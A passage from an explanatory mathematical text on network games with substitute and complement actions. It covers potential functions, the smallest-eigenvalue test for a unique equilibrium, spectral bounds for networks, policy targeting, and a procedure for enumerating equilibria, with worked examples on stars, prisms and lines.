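where xᵀ is the list x written as a row, so that xᵀx̄ is the sum of all the products x̄_i x_i. Multiplying out gives

φ(x) = Σ_i (x̄_i x_i − ½ x_i²) − ½δ Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

The double sum counts every pair of players twice, and the ½ in front corrects for this, so each linked pair contributes −δg_ij x_i x_j once. The terms of φ that contain x_i are therefore exactly the terms of U_i, so φ and U_i change by the same amount when only player i changes action.

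This works only because the network is symmetric. The interaction between i and j enters i's payoff with weight g_ij and j's payoff with weight g_ji, and a single term in φ can match both only if the two weights are equal.

The potential differs from welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, because that sum counts each interaction twice, once for each player it harms. With two linked players, targets of 1 and δ = 0.25, the potential is highest at the equilibrium, where both play 0.8, but the sum of payoffs is highest when both play 0.67.

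The local public goods game generally has no potential function, because the curvature of the benefit can differ between players. But it has the same equilibria as the quadratic game, so φ can be used to study them in both games.

### Why the test works

Consider the problem of maximising φ over all lists of nonnegative actions. The derivative with respect to x_i is

∂φ/∂x_i = x̄_i − x_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

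At a maximum, this derivative is zero for every player with a positive action. For a player at zero, it must be zero or negative, since otherwise raising x_i would raise φ. An active player's best reply is x̄_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j, which makes the derivative zero. A player stays at zero when that expression is zero or negative, and the derivative is then zero or negative too. The first-order conditions of the maximisation problem are therefore the equilibrium conditions.

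Every maximum of φ is therefore an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can also be a saddle point, from which φ rises in some directions and falls in others. The game has only one equilibrium if φ is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards in every direction.

To see when this is the case, start at a list x and move a distance t in the direction v. The potential becomes

φ(x + tv) = φ(x) + t Σ_i v_i ∂φ/∂x_i − ½t² vᵀ(I + δG)v

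The last term contains the curvature. Since G is symmetric, v is a sum of components along eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If c_k is the length of the component along the kth eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ_k, then

vᵀ(I + δG)v = Σ_k (1 + δλ_k) c_k²

The smallest coefficient in this sum is 1 + δλ_min(G). If it is positive, the sum is positive for every direction v. If it is zero or negative, φ does not curve downwards in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. So φ is strictly concave exactly when 1 + δλ_min(G) > 0, or equivalently δ|λ_min(G)| < 1.

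Suppose φ is strictly concave and x and y are two different equilibria. At x, the derivative of φ is zero for each active player, and zero or negative for each player whose action is zero and can only increase. The slope of φ along the line from x to y is therefore zero or negative at x. The same argument at y, with the direction reversed, shows that this slope is zero or positive at y. But the slope of a strictly concave function decreases along any line, so two different equilibria cannot exist.

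The curvature of the potential does not depend on the targets, so the test holds whether or not the targets are equal. The same proof covers links of either sign. Under pure complements, the matrix in the potential is I − δG and the condition becomes δλ_max(G) < 1, where λ_max(G) is the largest eigenvalue of G.

With all targets equal to 1 and δ = 0.4, both six-player networks have an equilibrium in which everyone plays 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.455. In the prism, the smallest coefficient is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the potential φ falls in every direction from this equilibrium and there is no other. In the complete bipartite network, the smallest coefficient is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and φ rises by 0.6t² if one group raises its actions by t and the other lowers its actions by t. If they continue until the second group reaches zero, and the first group then raises its actions to 1, they arrive at a second equilibrium.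 The value of φ is 1.36 at the first equilibrium and 1.5 at the second.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Under pure substitutes, no player wants to exceed their target. If targets are positive, every best reply therefore lies in the box where 0 ≤ x_i ≤ x̄_i for each i, and Bramoullé and Kranton prove that an equilibrium exists with the same fixed-point argument as for games with a cap. For symmetric networks, existence also follows from the potential φ. Because φ is continuous, it reaches a maximum at some point in the box, and this point is an equilibrium.

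A player whose target is zero or negative never acts and so does not affect the argument. Naghizadeh and Liu use the theory of linear complementarity problems to reach the same conclusion for targets of any sign. These problems are systems of linear equations and inequalities in which one variable in each pair must be zero.

Games of substitutes in general offer no such guarantee. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) describes games with linear best replies as an exception in a class where an equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (2026) gives an example with two actions per player that has no equilibrium unless players randomise. The players are arranged in a cycle, and each wants to do the opposite of the previous player. With three players, if the first acts, the second does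 not, the third does, and the first then wants to stop. If the players can instead choose any amount between 0 and 1, and each wants their own action and the previous player's to sum to 1, it is an equilibrium for all three to play ½.

### Computing the equilibrium when the test is passed

A game can pass the test and still have inactive players in equilibrium. Consider a star network in which a central player is linked to three leaves, who are not linked to each other. Its smallest eigenvalue is −√3, or about −1.73, so at δ = 0.4 the product of δ and the eigenvalue's absolute value is 0.69 and the game passes. With targets of 1, solving the linear equations (I + δG)x = x̄ gives −0.38 for the centre and 1.15 for each leaf. Replacing −0.38 with 0 is not enough, because the leaves' 1.15 was a response to −0.38. In the equilibrium, the centre plays 0 and each leaf plays 1.

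A safe method is to let players revise one at a time. Each revision raises the reviser's payoff in the quadratic game, and so raises φ by the same amount. When φ is strictly concave, repeated revisions lead to its single highest point. In the star, start with everyone at zero and let the centre move first:

| Player revising | New action |
|---|---|
| Centre | 1 |
| Leaves, in turn | 0.6 each |
| Centre | 0.28 |
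| Leaves, in turn | 0.888 each |
| Centre | 0 |
| Leaves, in turn | 1 each |

After this nobody wants to change.

### Above the threshold

When δ|λ_min(G)| exceeds 1, the potential φ still has a highest point in the box, and this point is still an equilibrium. At least one player is inactive there, as Bramoullé and colleagues state in their Proposition 3. If everyone were active, all the derivatives would be zero, and a small move along the eigenvector of λ_min(G) would raise φ, because φ curves upwards in that direction. The point would then not be the highest.

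If the game also has an equilibrium in which everyone is active, it has at least two equilibria. The simplest case is a regular network, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k. If all targets are 1, the game on such a network always has an equilibrium in which everyone plays 1/(1 + δk). With equal targets, a game on a regular network therefore has one equilibrium if δ|λ_min(G)| is below 1 and several if it is above 1.

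At the threshold, φ is flat along the eigenvector. From an equilibrium with everyone active, moving a short way along the eigenvector gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. In the complete bipartite network at δ = 1/3, one group can play 0.5 + t and the other 0.5 − t for any t between −0.5 and 0.5. Total activity is 3 in all these equilibria. Bramoullé and colleagues show that when targets are equal, all equilibria at the threshold have the same total activity.

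The test is also exact for some networks that are not regular. In a line of four players with targets of 1, there is an equilibrium with everyone active for every δ below 1. The end players play 1/(1 + δ − δ²) and the middle players play (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²). The smallest eigenvalue is −1.62, so the threshold for δ is 0.618. At δ = 0.7, the actions in this equilibrium are 0.83, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.83, but there is also an equilibrium with actions of 1, 0, 0.59 and 0.59, and its mirror image.

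### The star with equal targets

The four-player star fails the test when δ is at least 1/√3 (about 0.577), but with equal targets it has a single equilibrium for every δ below 1.

| δ | Centre | Each leaf | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | (1 − 3δ)/(1 − 3δ²) | (1 − δ)/(1 − 3δ²) | 1 |
| from 1/3 to just below 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 2 |

To see why, let c be the centre's action. Each leaf plays 1 − δc, so the centre's best reply to the leaves is

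max(0, 1 − 3δ + 3δ²c)

An equilibrium is a value of c at which this expression equals c. The expression inside the bracket is a straight line in c with slope 3δ². The slope passes 1 at δ = 1/√3, where the eigenvalue test begins to fail. Above that value, a change in the centre's action produces a larger change in the line's height. But a line with a slope above 1 need not cross the diagonal between c = 0 and c = 1. When δ is between 1/3 and 1, the line is below the diagonal at both ends of this range, because its height is 1 − 3δ < 0 at c = 0 and 1 − 3δ(1 − δ) < 1 at c = 1. It therefore stays below the diagonal throughout, and the only equilibrium is at c = 0.

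The centre stops acting at δ = 1/3, well below the values of δ at which the network can have multiple equilibria. Above 1/3, only the leaves are active, and they are not linked to one another.

### The star with unequal targets

This result depends on the equal targets. Keep the star, let δ = 0.8, and give the centre a target of 3.4 and each leaf a target of 1.8. There are now three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Centre | Each leaf | Check |
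|---|---|---|---|
| All active | 1 | 1 | 3.4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1 and 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 |
| Only the centre | 3.4 | 0 | 1.8 − 0.8 × 3.4 = −0.92 |
| Only the leaves | 0 | 1.8 | 3.4 − 0.8 × 5.4 = −0.92 |

Such targets arise easily, as in Bramoullé and colleagues' example of households that divide their income between private consumption and a local public good. Suppose that each household spends 80 per cent of its resources on private consumption, counting what its neighbours provide as part of those resources, and that a neighbour's provision is a perfect substitute for its own. Then δ is 0.8 and, if a unit of the public good costs 1, a household's target is 20 per cent of its income. A central household with an income of 17 and three neighbours with incomes of 9 each have the targets in the table. The model then does not determine who pays for the public good, although with equal incomes the neighbours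 would certainly pay.

Let r be the centre's target divided by a leaf's. When the centre plays its target, the leaves do best by doing nothing if r is at least 1/δ. When the leaves play their targets, the centre does best by doing nothing if r is at most 3δ. Both equilibria therefore exist when 1/δ ≤ r ≤ 3δ.

| δ | Values of r with several equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.577 | 1.73 only |
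| 0.6 | 1.67 to 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 to 2.40 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 |

The range first appears at δ = 1/√3, the threshold of the smallest-eigenvalue test, where it contains only the ratio r = √3. It widens as δ rises, but includes equal targets only once δ reaches 1. Just above the threshold, an analyst who draws targets at random would seldom find more than one equilibrium.

Unequal targets can also remove equilibria. In an example by Naghizadeh and Liu, two linked players each have a target of 1, and δ = 2. In equilibrium, they can play 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ⅓ each. If the second player's target is 3 instead, the only equilibrium has the first player playing 0 and the second playing 3. A network game that fails the test may therefore have one equilibrium or several, depending on the targets.

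### When the test is exact

The targets in the star example come from a construction that works for any symmetric network. Choose the actions first, say 1 for everyone, and then set the targets to

x̄ = (I + δG)1

where 1 is a list of ones. All these targets are positive, because G has no negative entries, and by design everyone playing 1 is an equilibrium. If δ|λ_min(G)| exceeds 1, there is also an equilibrium with an inactive player, so the game has at least two. If δ|λ_min(G)| equals 1, small moves along the eigenvector give infinitely many.

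For a symmetric network, δ|λ_min(G)| < 1 is necessary and sufficient for the game to have a unique equilibrium for every list of positive targets. For a particular list, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The star, for example, keeps a single equilibrium far above the threshold. This is consistent with Naghizadeh and Liu's statement that the condition is necessary, because their theorem concerns uniqueness for all lists of targets.

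Naghizadeh and Liu prove it differently. They show that the game has exactly one equilibrium for every list of targets, whatever their signs, if and only if I + δG is a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the submatrix formed by one group of players' rows and columns. In the four-player star, the principal minors that include the centre and one, two or three leaves are 1 − δ², 1 − 2δ² and 1 − 3δ², and all the others are 1. As δ increases from zero, 1 − 3δ² is the first to stop being positive, at δ = 1/√3. A symmetric matrix is a P-matrix exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive, so for symmetric networks the P-matrix condition is equivalent to the eigenvalue condition. The P-matrix condition does not require symmetry, so it can also be used for directed networks.

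### Comparison with two other tests

The result of Ballester and colleagues on local complements and general competition also applies to pure substitutes. Linked players have a cross-effect of −δ and unlinked players a cross-effect of zero. In their decomposition, general competition between all pairs then has strength δ, and the relative complementarities are between players who are not linked. The network of these pairs is C − G, where C is the complete network, in which everyone has a link to everyone else. Own concavity net of general competition is 1 − δ, so their condition reads 1 − δ > δλ_max(C − G), or

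δ < 1/(1 + λ_max(C − G))

With equal targets, this guarantees both that the equilibrium is unique and that everyone is active in it.

The contraction test requires δ < 1/λ_max(G), the same condition as under complements. The uniqueness proof based on |x − y| ≤ δG|x − y| also works for substitutes, because the absolute values remove the direction of the interaction. A cruder version doesn't use eigenvalues. Since λ_max(G) never exceeds the largest number of neighbours any player has, it is enough for δ times that number to be below 1.

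The table shows how large δ can be before each test stops guaranteeing a unique equilibrium. The last column shows how large δ can be before the equilibrium actually stops being unique when all targets are equal.

| Network | 1/(1 + λ_max(C − G)) | Contraction, 1/λ_max(G) | Smallest eigenvalue | In fact, equal targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Complete bipartite, six players | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
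| Star, four players | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1 |
| Complete, six players | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest-eigenvalue test is never stricter than the contraction test, because |λ_min(G)| cannot exceed λ_max(G) when no link has a negative weight. Bramoullé and colleagues argue by contradiction that it is also never stricter than the test of Ballester and colleagues. Suppose that some δ passed the Ballester test but lay above the smallest-eigenvalue threshold. Then everyone would be active in the only equilibrium, which contradicts Proposition 3, since that proposition implies an equilibrium with someone inactive.

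The smallest-eigenvalue test is strictly better than that of Ballester and colleagues whenever every player has fewer than n/2 neighbours. A footnote in the article gives this condition as "no more than n/2", which is incorrect because each of the six players in the complete bipartite network has exactly three neighbours and the two thresholds are equal. The proof in the appendix uses the correct condition. Parise and Ozdaglar, who study a wider class of games, also find that the smallest-eigenvalue condition is the least restrictive of their conditions for symmetric networks.

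Each of the weaker tests has its own use. In the star, the centre stops acting exactly at the limit of 1/3 from Ballester and colleagues, so that test shows whether everyone takes part. Passing the contraction test guarantees that play settles down even if all players revise at the same time. The prism at δ = 0.4 fails this test, and simultaneous revisions from zero alternate forever between 0 and 1, although the only equilibrium is 0.455.

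On the complete network, many games fail the contraction test but pass the smallest-eigenvalue test. When all players' changes sum to zero, the changes of each player's neighbours add up to minus that player's own change. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore −1 for any number of players n, while the largest is n − 1. In Cournot competition between firms with identical products, δ is ½, so the game fails the contraction test once there are three firms. It passes the smallest-eigenvalue test with any number of firms, since ½ × 1 is below 1. With six firms and a target of 3, each firm produces 3/(1 + 2.5) = 0.86.

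The contraction and smallest-eigenvalue tests always agree on bipartite networks, where players fall into two groups and links run only between the groups. Reversing the sign of one group's entries in an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue −λ, so the smallest eigenvalue is minus the largest. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* shows a strategic counterpart, that relabelling players' actions can turn a game of substitutes into a game of complements exactly when the network is bipartite.

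In the linear game, one way to relabel the actions is to record the second group's as shortfalls from their targets, z_j = x̄_j − x_j. When the first group does more, these shortfalls grow, and larger shortfalls lead the first group to do more. The result is a game of complements with a cap, since a shortfall cannot exceed the target. Capped games of complements have only one equilibrium when targets are positive, but here the second group's new targets are zero. In the complete bipartite network at δ = 0.4, the first group's new targets are 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. The uniqueness result for capped games therefore does not apply, and the relabelled game has the same three equilibria as the original, one with everyone active and two with only one group active.

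## How the pattern of links sets the eigenvalues

Adding a link can lower the δ at which a game of complements fails its test and raise the δ at which a game of substitutes fails. For example, linking the two ends of a three-player line turns it into a triangle. The largest eigenvalue rises from 1.41 to 2, so a game of complements fails at δ = 0.5 instead of 0.71. The smallest eigenvalue rises from −1.41 to −1, so a game of substitutes passes up to δ = 1 instead of 0.71.

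Both movements follow from one expression. Give each player i a number ε_i, scaled so that the squares of these numbers sum to 1, and compute

εᵀGε = Σ_i Σ_j g_ij ε_i ε_j

For a symmetric network, writing ε as a combination of the eigenvectors of G turns this into a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so its maximum is λ_max(G) and its minimum is λ_min(G). Every link in this section has weight 1.

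### The largest eigenvalue and the number of links

If every ε_i equals 1/√n, the expression equals twice the number of links divided by n, which is the average number of neighbours. The largest eigenvalue is at least this average. It is also at most the highest number of neighbours any player has. For the player with the largest entry in the eigenvector, the neighbours' entries sum to the eigenvalue times the player's own entry. None of the neighbours' entries is larger than the player's own, so the eigenvalue is at most that player's number of neighbours.

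In the four-player star, the average number of links per player is 1.5, the maximum is 3, and the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is 1.73. In a regular network, all three numbers are equal.

Adding a link never lowers the largest eigenvalue. Its eigenvector ε has no negative entries, so the link adds a nonnegative term to εᵀGε. For complements, adding links therefore lowers the limit on δ or leaves it unchanged.

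### The smallest eigenvalue and two-sidedness

Giving linked players numbers of opposite sign lowers εᵀGε. Bramoullé and colleagues sort the players into two groups by the sign of their entry in the eigenvector of λ_min. Links between the groups then contribute negative terms, and links within a group contribute positive ones. λ_min is far below zero when the players split into two groups with many links between them and few within them.

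This gives a bound that needs only counting. Split the players into any two groups, and set ε_i to 1/√n in one and −1/√n in the other. Each link across contributes −2/n and each link within a group contributes 2/n, so

|λ_min(G)| ≥ (2/n) × (links between groups − links within groups)

For the complete bipartite network with six players, the bound is (2/6) × 9 = 3, which is exact. In the prism, the best split puts players 1, 4 and 5 on one side. Seven links then run between the two sides and two do not, so the bound is 1.67, below the true value of 2. The bound also falls short when players differ in importance. For the star it is 1.5 instead of 1.73, because the centre should get a larger number than the leaves.

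Bramoullé and colleagues also show that if players are grouped by their signs in the eigenvector for λ_min, removing links within the groups or adding links between them cannot reduce |λ_min|. In the prism, removing the link between players 2 and 3 raises |λ_min| from 2 to about 2.22. Also removing the link between 4 and 5, and adding links between 2 and 4 and between 3 and 5, turns the prism into the complete bipartite network and raises |λ_min| to 3, the highest value possible for a network of six players.

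### Adding links around a circle

The smallest eigenvalue is 0 in a network with no links and −1 in the complete network. In between, |λ_min| has to rise and then fall, but not necessarily smoothly. Bramoullé and colleagues illustrate this with 19 players on a circle, each linked to the k nearest players, k/2 on each side. The last two columns show the value of δ at which each test begins to fail.

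| Neighbours, k (also λ_max) | \|λ_min\| | Limit, complements | Limit, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2.62 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 3.04 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 3.82 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 3.99 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.89 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

With two neighbours each, the players almost alternate between up and down. They can't alternate perfectly because there are 19 of them, an odd number, so the value is 1.97 rather than 2.

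The peak at 14 neighbours has a different cause. Each player is then linked to everyone except the four players on the far side of the circle. In the eigenvector of λ_min, the changes form two complete waves around the circle, so players on opposite sides move together. If a player at the top of a wave goes up by 1, the four on the far side go up by 2.99 in total. The 14 neighbours must then go down by 3.99 in total, because all 19 changes sum to zero. The dip at ten neighbours occurs because only whole numbers of waves fit around the circle, and with ten neighbours, neither two waves nor three make the neighbours move fully opposite to the player.

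### Where firms innovate

Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to research spending, where firms learn from the firms they are linked to and spend less as a result. They start with two localities, each containing four firms arranged in a ring, and add four links in one of two ways. In the first network, each firm gets a link to a firm in the other locality. In the second, two firms in each locality get such a link, and the other two are linked to each other. Every firm has three neighbours in both networks, but |λ_min| is 3 in the first, which has more links between localities, and about 2.24 in the second.

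If each firm's target is 1 and δ is below 1/3, every firm in both networks spends 1/(1 + 3δ). When δ is between 1/3 and 0.447, the predictions for the two networks differ. At δ = 0.4, the only outcome in the first network that survives small disturbances is for four firms to spend 1 each and the other four to spend nothing. In the second network, all eight firms spend 0.45. Bramoullé and colleagues conclude that spillovers over long distances can concentrate innovation, while stronger local links spread it out.

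In the first network each locality keeps two innovators, so innovation is concentrated among firms, not places. The effect of a new link depends on whether it joins firms that would otherwise move in opposite directions, not on distance itself. If the firms around each ring are numbered from 1 to 4 so that the distant links join firms with the same number, exchanging the partners of firms 3 and 4 in one locality keeps all four added links distant but creates a cycle of five firms. The firms in this cycle cannot all move in the opposite direction to their neighbours, and |λ_min| falls from 3 to 2.41. At δ = 0.4 all eight firms innovate again. An extra local link in a ring of four always joins two firms that would move together.

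### Random networks

Suppose that each pair among n players is linked with probability p, independently of the others. Standard results on random matrices then give

λ_max ≈ np and |λ_min| ≈ 2√(np(1 − p))

provided that the average number of neighbours is large compared with the logarithm of n. The first value comes from the average link, which is the same for all pairs. The second comes from the random variation around that average, which has no systematic two-sided pattern for a seesaw to use.

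With n = 1000 and p = 0.05, the largest eigenvalue is about 50 and the smallest is about −13.8. The limit on δ is 0.02 for complements and 0.07 for substitutes. Doubling n at the same p doubles the largest eigenvalue but multiplies the smallest by about 1.4.

In a market of 500 buyers and 500 sellers where each buyer is linked to each seller with probability 0.1, players again have 50 neighbours on average. But the smallest eigenvalue is about −50, so substitutes no longer have an advantage.

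### One pocket can set the limit

A network can have a very negative smallest eigenvalue even if most of it is not two-sided. If ε_i is zero for everyone outside some group, εᵀGε depends only on the links inside that group. So |λ_min| for the whole network is at least as large as |λ_min| for any group of players with all the links among them. *Combinatorial upper bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of a graph* (2024) builds its bounds from bipartite groups. For example, a player and 200 neighbours who are not linked to one another form a star, so |λ_min| is at least √200 ≈ 14.1. One such hub would have a larger effect on |λ_min| than the random variation among 1000 players in the example above.

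Trevisan (2008), in *Max Cut and the Smallest Eigenvalue*, shows that the converse also holds for regular networks, where |λ_min| comes close to its maximum, the number of neighbours, only if some group is nearly two-sided and nearly cut off from the rest. *Singular Values Versus Expansion in Directed and Undirected Graphs* (2025) restates the measure behind this result, the bipartiteness ratio. For a group split into two sides, this measure takes the link ends held by members and finds the share that belong to links within a side or to outsiders. The ratio is the smallest such share over all groups and splits. It is 0 for the complete bipartite network and 4/18 for the prism.

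A sample of the network can pass the substitutes test even when the whole network fails, because the sample may miss the pocket that sets the limit. But if a sample that includes all links among its players fails the test, the whole network fails too.

### An upper limit from overlapping groups

To show that a game of substitutes meets the eigenvalue condition, an analyst needs an upper limit on |λ_min|. The largest number of neighbours any player has is such a limit, but it is often far too high. *Some observations on the smallest adjacency eigenvalue of a graph* (Cioabă, Elzinga and Gregory, 2019) gives a better one for networks made of close-knit groups. A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and two linked players count as a clique. If the links can be divided into cliques so that each link belongs to exactly one clique and no player is in more than r of them,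 then |λ_min| is at most r.

The proof is short. Within a clique, the terms of εᵀGε add up to

(Σ ε_i)² − Σ ε_i²

which is at least −Σ ε_i². Adding up over all cliques counts each player's ε_i² at most r times, so the total is at least −r.

The prism consists of two triangles and three single links. Each player is in one triangle and one single link, so the bound is 2, which is exact. In a town where everyone belongs to one firm of 50 people and one club of 20, all members of a firm or club are linked, and no two people share both, each person has 68 neighbours. λ_max is therefore 68, and the condition for complements fails at δ = 0.015. The condition for substitutes holds for every δ below 0.5, however large the firms and clubs are. In a network without triangles, every clique is a single link, so the bound is the highest number of neighbours.

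### Bounds from local counts

Sometimes the full network is too large to analyse or only partly known, but surveys or samples give the number of links, triangles and other small patterns per player. *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (Preciado, Oh and Jadbabaie, 2011) derives bounds on both eigenvalues from these counts. The bounds rely on the fact that the sum of the kth powers of the eigenvalues equals the number of closed walks of k steps, which are routes along links that end where they began. Write m_k for the average kth power of the eigenvalues, k_i for the number of i's neighbours and t_i for the number of triangles that include i. Then m_1 is zero, and the next four averages are as follows.

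| Average | Total count, to divide by n | Prism |
|---|---|---|
| m_2 | 2 × links | 3 |
| m_3 | 6 × triangles | 2 |
| m_4 | 8 × four-player cycles + 2Σk_i² − 2 × links | 19 |
| m_5 | 10 × five-player cycles + 10Σk_i t_i − 30 × triangles | 30 |

The published formula for m_4 subtracts the number of links once instead of twice. For example, a network of two nodes joined by one link has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so m_4 is 1, but the published formula gives 1.5.

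These averages restrict how close to zero the extreme eigenvalues can be. For any numbers u and v, the product (λ − λ_min)(u + vλ)² is never negative at an eigenvalue λ, so its average over all eigenvalues is not negative either. Choosing u and v to make this requirement as strict as possible gives a bound that uses only links and triangles. The smallest eigenvalue is no higher than the lower root of

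m_2c² − m_3c − m_2² = 0

and a similar argument shows that the largest is no lower than the upper root. For the prism the roots are −1.43 and 2.10, against true values of −2 and 3. More triangles move both roots up, which matches their opposite effects on the two tests.

With all four averages, the bounds are the lowest and highest roots of the cubic c³ + ac² + bc + d, whose coefficients solve

m_3 + am_2 + d = 0

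m_4 + am_3 + bm_2 = 0

m_5 + am_4 + bm_3 + dm_2 = 0

For the prism this gives −1.97 and 2.94, close to the true values.

Preciado and colleagues also report the counts for the part of Facebook within two steps of one user. It has 2,404 people and 22,786 friendships, an average of 19 friends per person. By the cubic, the largest eigenvalue is at least 45 and the smallest is at most −4.9. Complements therefore fail the test at δ = 0.022, less than half the value estimated from the average number of friends.

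In 100 such samples, the bound on the largest eigenvalue was very close to the true value. The bound on the smallest eigenvalue was looser but correlated strongly with the true value. Both bounds understate how far the eigenvalues are from zero, so they can prove that a game fails a test but not that it passes. They therefore can't provide sufficient conditions for equilibrium, although Preciado and colleagues present them as a way to do so.

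### Shocks and targeted policy

The eigenvectors also show where a policy has the most effect. As long as everyone stays active, the part of a policy along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is amplified by a factor of 1/(1 − δλ) under complements and 1/(1 + δλ) under substitutes.

Galeotti and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2020) study a planner who changes the players' targets to maximize total payoff. The cost is the sum of the squared changes, and it cannot exceed a fixed budget. In several standard games, total payoff is proportional to the sum of the squared actions. If the constant of proportionality is positive, as in their investment game, the best policy multiplies the targets' existing component along each eigenvector by 1 + α/(μ − α). Here α is the square of that eigenvector's amplification factor, and μ is the value of an extra unit of budget, which falls as the budget grows.

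For example, two linked players whose actions are substitutes, with δ = 0.5 and targets of 3 and 2, choose actions of 2.67 and 0.67. The squares of these actions sum to 7.6. The amplification factor is 2 for opposite changes in the targets and 0.67 for equal ones, so its square, α, is 4 and 0.44 respectively. With a budget of 0.143, μ is 12. The planner's best policy increases the difference between the targets by half and their average by only 4 per cent, so the targets become 3.35 and 1.85. The actions become 3.23 and 0.23, and the sum of their squares rises to 10.5. Spending the same budget on raising both targets equally would increase the sum only to 8.8. The best policy reduces the second player's action because the first player responds by doing more.

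Galeotti and colleagues prove that as the planner's budget grows, the best policy approaches a pattern given by one eigenvector of the network. When actions are complements, this is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the planner raises everyone's target. When actions are substitutes, it is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and the planner raises targets on one side of the network and lowers them on the other.

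The budget needed to guarantee a near-optimal result from the single pattern depends on the gap between the extreme eigenvalue and the next one. In one network, the lowest two eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64. In a second, similar-looking network, they are −2.62 and −2.30, and two different splits of the players work almost equally well. With δ = 0.1 and initial targets of the same overall size, the required budget is about 23 times larger in the second network.

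The zero floor on actions limits these results under substitutes. In the two-player example, the second player's action reaches zero at a budget of 0.31, and the formula gives a negative action at larger budgets. Galeotti and colleagues allow negative actions in their main model and note that, with a floor, the results hold only for small enough budgets. The advice to concentrate a large budget on one pattern therefore requires a separate check that every player the intervention discourages is still active.

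### Why bipartite networks treat both games alike

On a bipartite network |λ_min| equals λ_max, so complements and substitutes have the same limit on δ. No other connected network has this property. The proof replaces each entry of the eigenvector of λ_min with its absolute value. Links between entries of the same sign contribute as before, and links between entries of opposite signs now contribute positive terms. The new total is at least |λ_min| and at most λ_max. So |λ_min| can equal λ_max only if every link joined entries of opposite signs, which makes the network bipartite.

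The relabelling theorem in Philip Neary's *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (October 2026) covers games with two actions per player and payoffs of any form. Swapping the labels "high" and "low" on one player's actions turns complements into substitutes, and substitutes into complements, on each of that player's links. If both players on a link are relabelled, the two changes cancel. Turning complements into substitutes on every link therefore requires relabelling exactly one of the two players on each link, which is possible if and only if the network is bipartite.

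Renaming neither creates nor destroys equilibria. Games of complements always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, so games of substitutes on bipartite networks do too. Neary shows that games of substitutes are not guaranteed to have one on any other network. Every other network contains a cycle with an odd number of players, and if each of them wants to do the opposite of the previous one, no such equilibrium exists. Neary gives everyone off the cycle one action that is always best, so that the rest of the network does not interfere.

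This construction relies on unequal influence, since each player on the cycle responds mainly to the one before. When influence is mutual and equal, the problem can disappear. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a game in which "rebels" earn one unit for each neighbour who chooses differently. If all players are rebels, then on every network the game has a potential function and therefore an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

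Neary's guarantee also requires all players to respond in the same direction. Pei and colleagues consider bipartite networks with rebels on one side and conformists, who want to match their neighbours, on the other. With two actions, an equilibrium in which no one randomises exists only if every player has an even number of neighbours. The complete bipartite network with three players on each side therefore has none, although it has one if all six are rebels or all six are conformists. Renaming the actions on one side does not make all players respond in the same direction, because it only swaps the rebels and the conformists.

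## Finding every equilibrium when the test fails

When a game of substitutes fails the smallest-eigenvalue test, an analyst can still find all its equilibria by trying every set of active players. Once a set is chosen, the zero floor causes no difficulty because the active players' best replies are linear and everyone else plays zero.

### The procedure

Let A be a set of active players, G_A the links among them, and x_A and x̄_A their actions and targets. Bramoullé and colleagues show that positive actions x_A, with zero for everyone else, form an equilibrium exactly when

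(I + δG_A)x_A = x̄_A

δ Σ_j g_ij x_j ≥ x̄_i for every player i outside A

The equation makes each active player's action a best reply to the others. The inequality means that the active players do enough to keep every outsider at zero. The procedure is therefore:

1. Choose a set A.
2. Solve the equation for x_A.
3. Reject the set if any action in the solution is zero or negative.
4. Reject the set if any outsider would want to play more than zero.
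5. Otherwise, record the equilibrium. Then go on to the next set.

If the matrix I + δG_A has an inverse, the set A supports at most one equilibrium. The matrix has no inverse only when −1/δ is an eigenvalue of G_A. This happens at finitely many values of δ, so at all other values the number of equilibria is finite.

### The four-player line

Four players in a line can form 15 nonempty sets of active players. With targets of 1 and δ = 0.7, the procedure gives the following results.

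| Active players | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one player | 1 | rejected: a player with no active neighbour wants to play 1 |
| 1, 2 (or 3, 4) | 0.59 each | rejected: player 4 (or 1) wants to play 1 |
| 2, 3 | 0.59 each | rejected: players 1 and 4 want to play 0.59 |
| 1, 3 (or 2, 4) | 1 each | rejected: player 4 (or 1) wants to play 0.3 |
| 1, 4 | 1 each | rejected: players 2 and 3 want to play 0.3 |
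| 1, 2, 3 (or 2, 3, 4) | 15, −20, 15 | rejected: negative action |
| 1, 3, 4 (or 1, 2, 4) | 1, 0.59, 0.59 (or 0.59, 0.59, 1) | equilibrium |
| All four | 0.83, 0.25, 0.25, 0.83 | equilibrium |

The three equilibria given earlier for this line are therefore the only ones. For other values of δ below 1, the formulas are:

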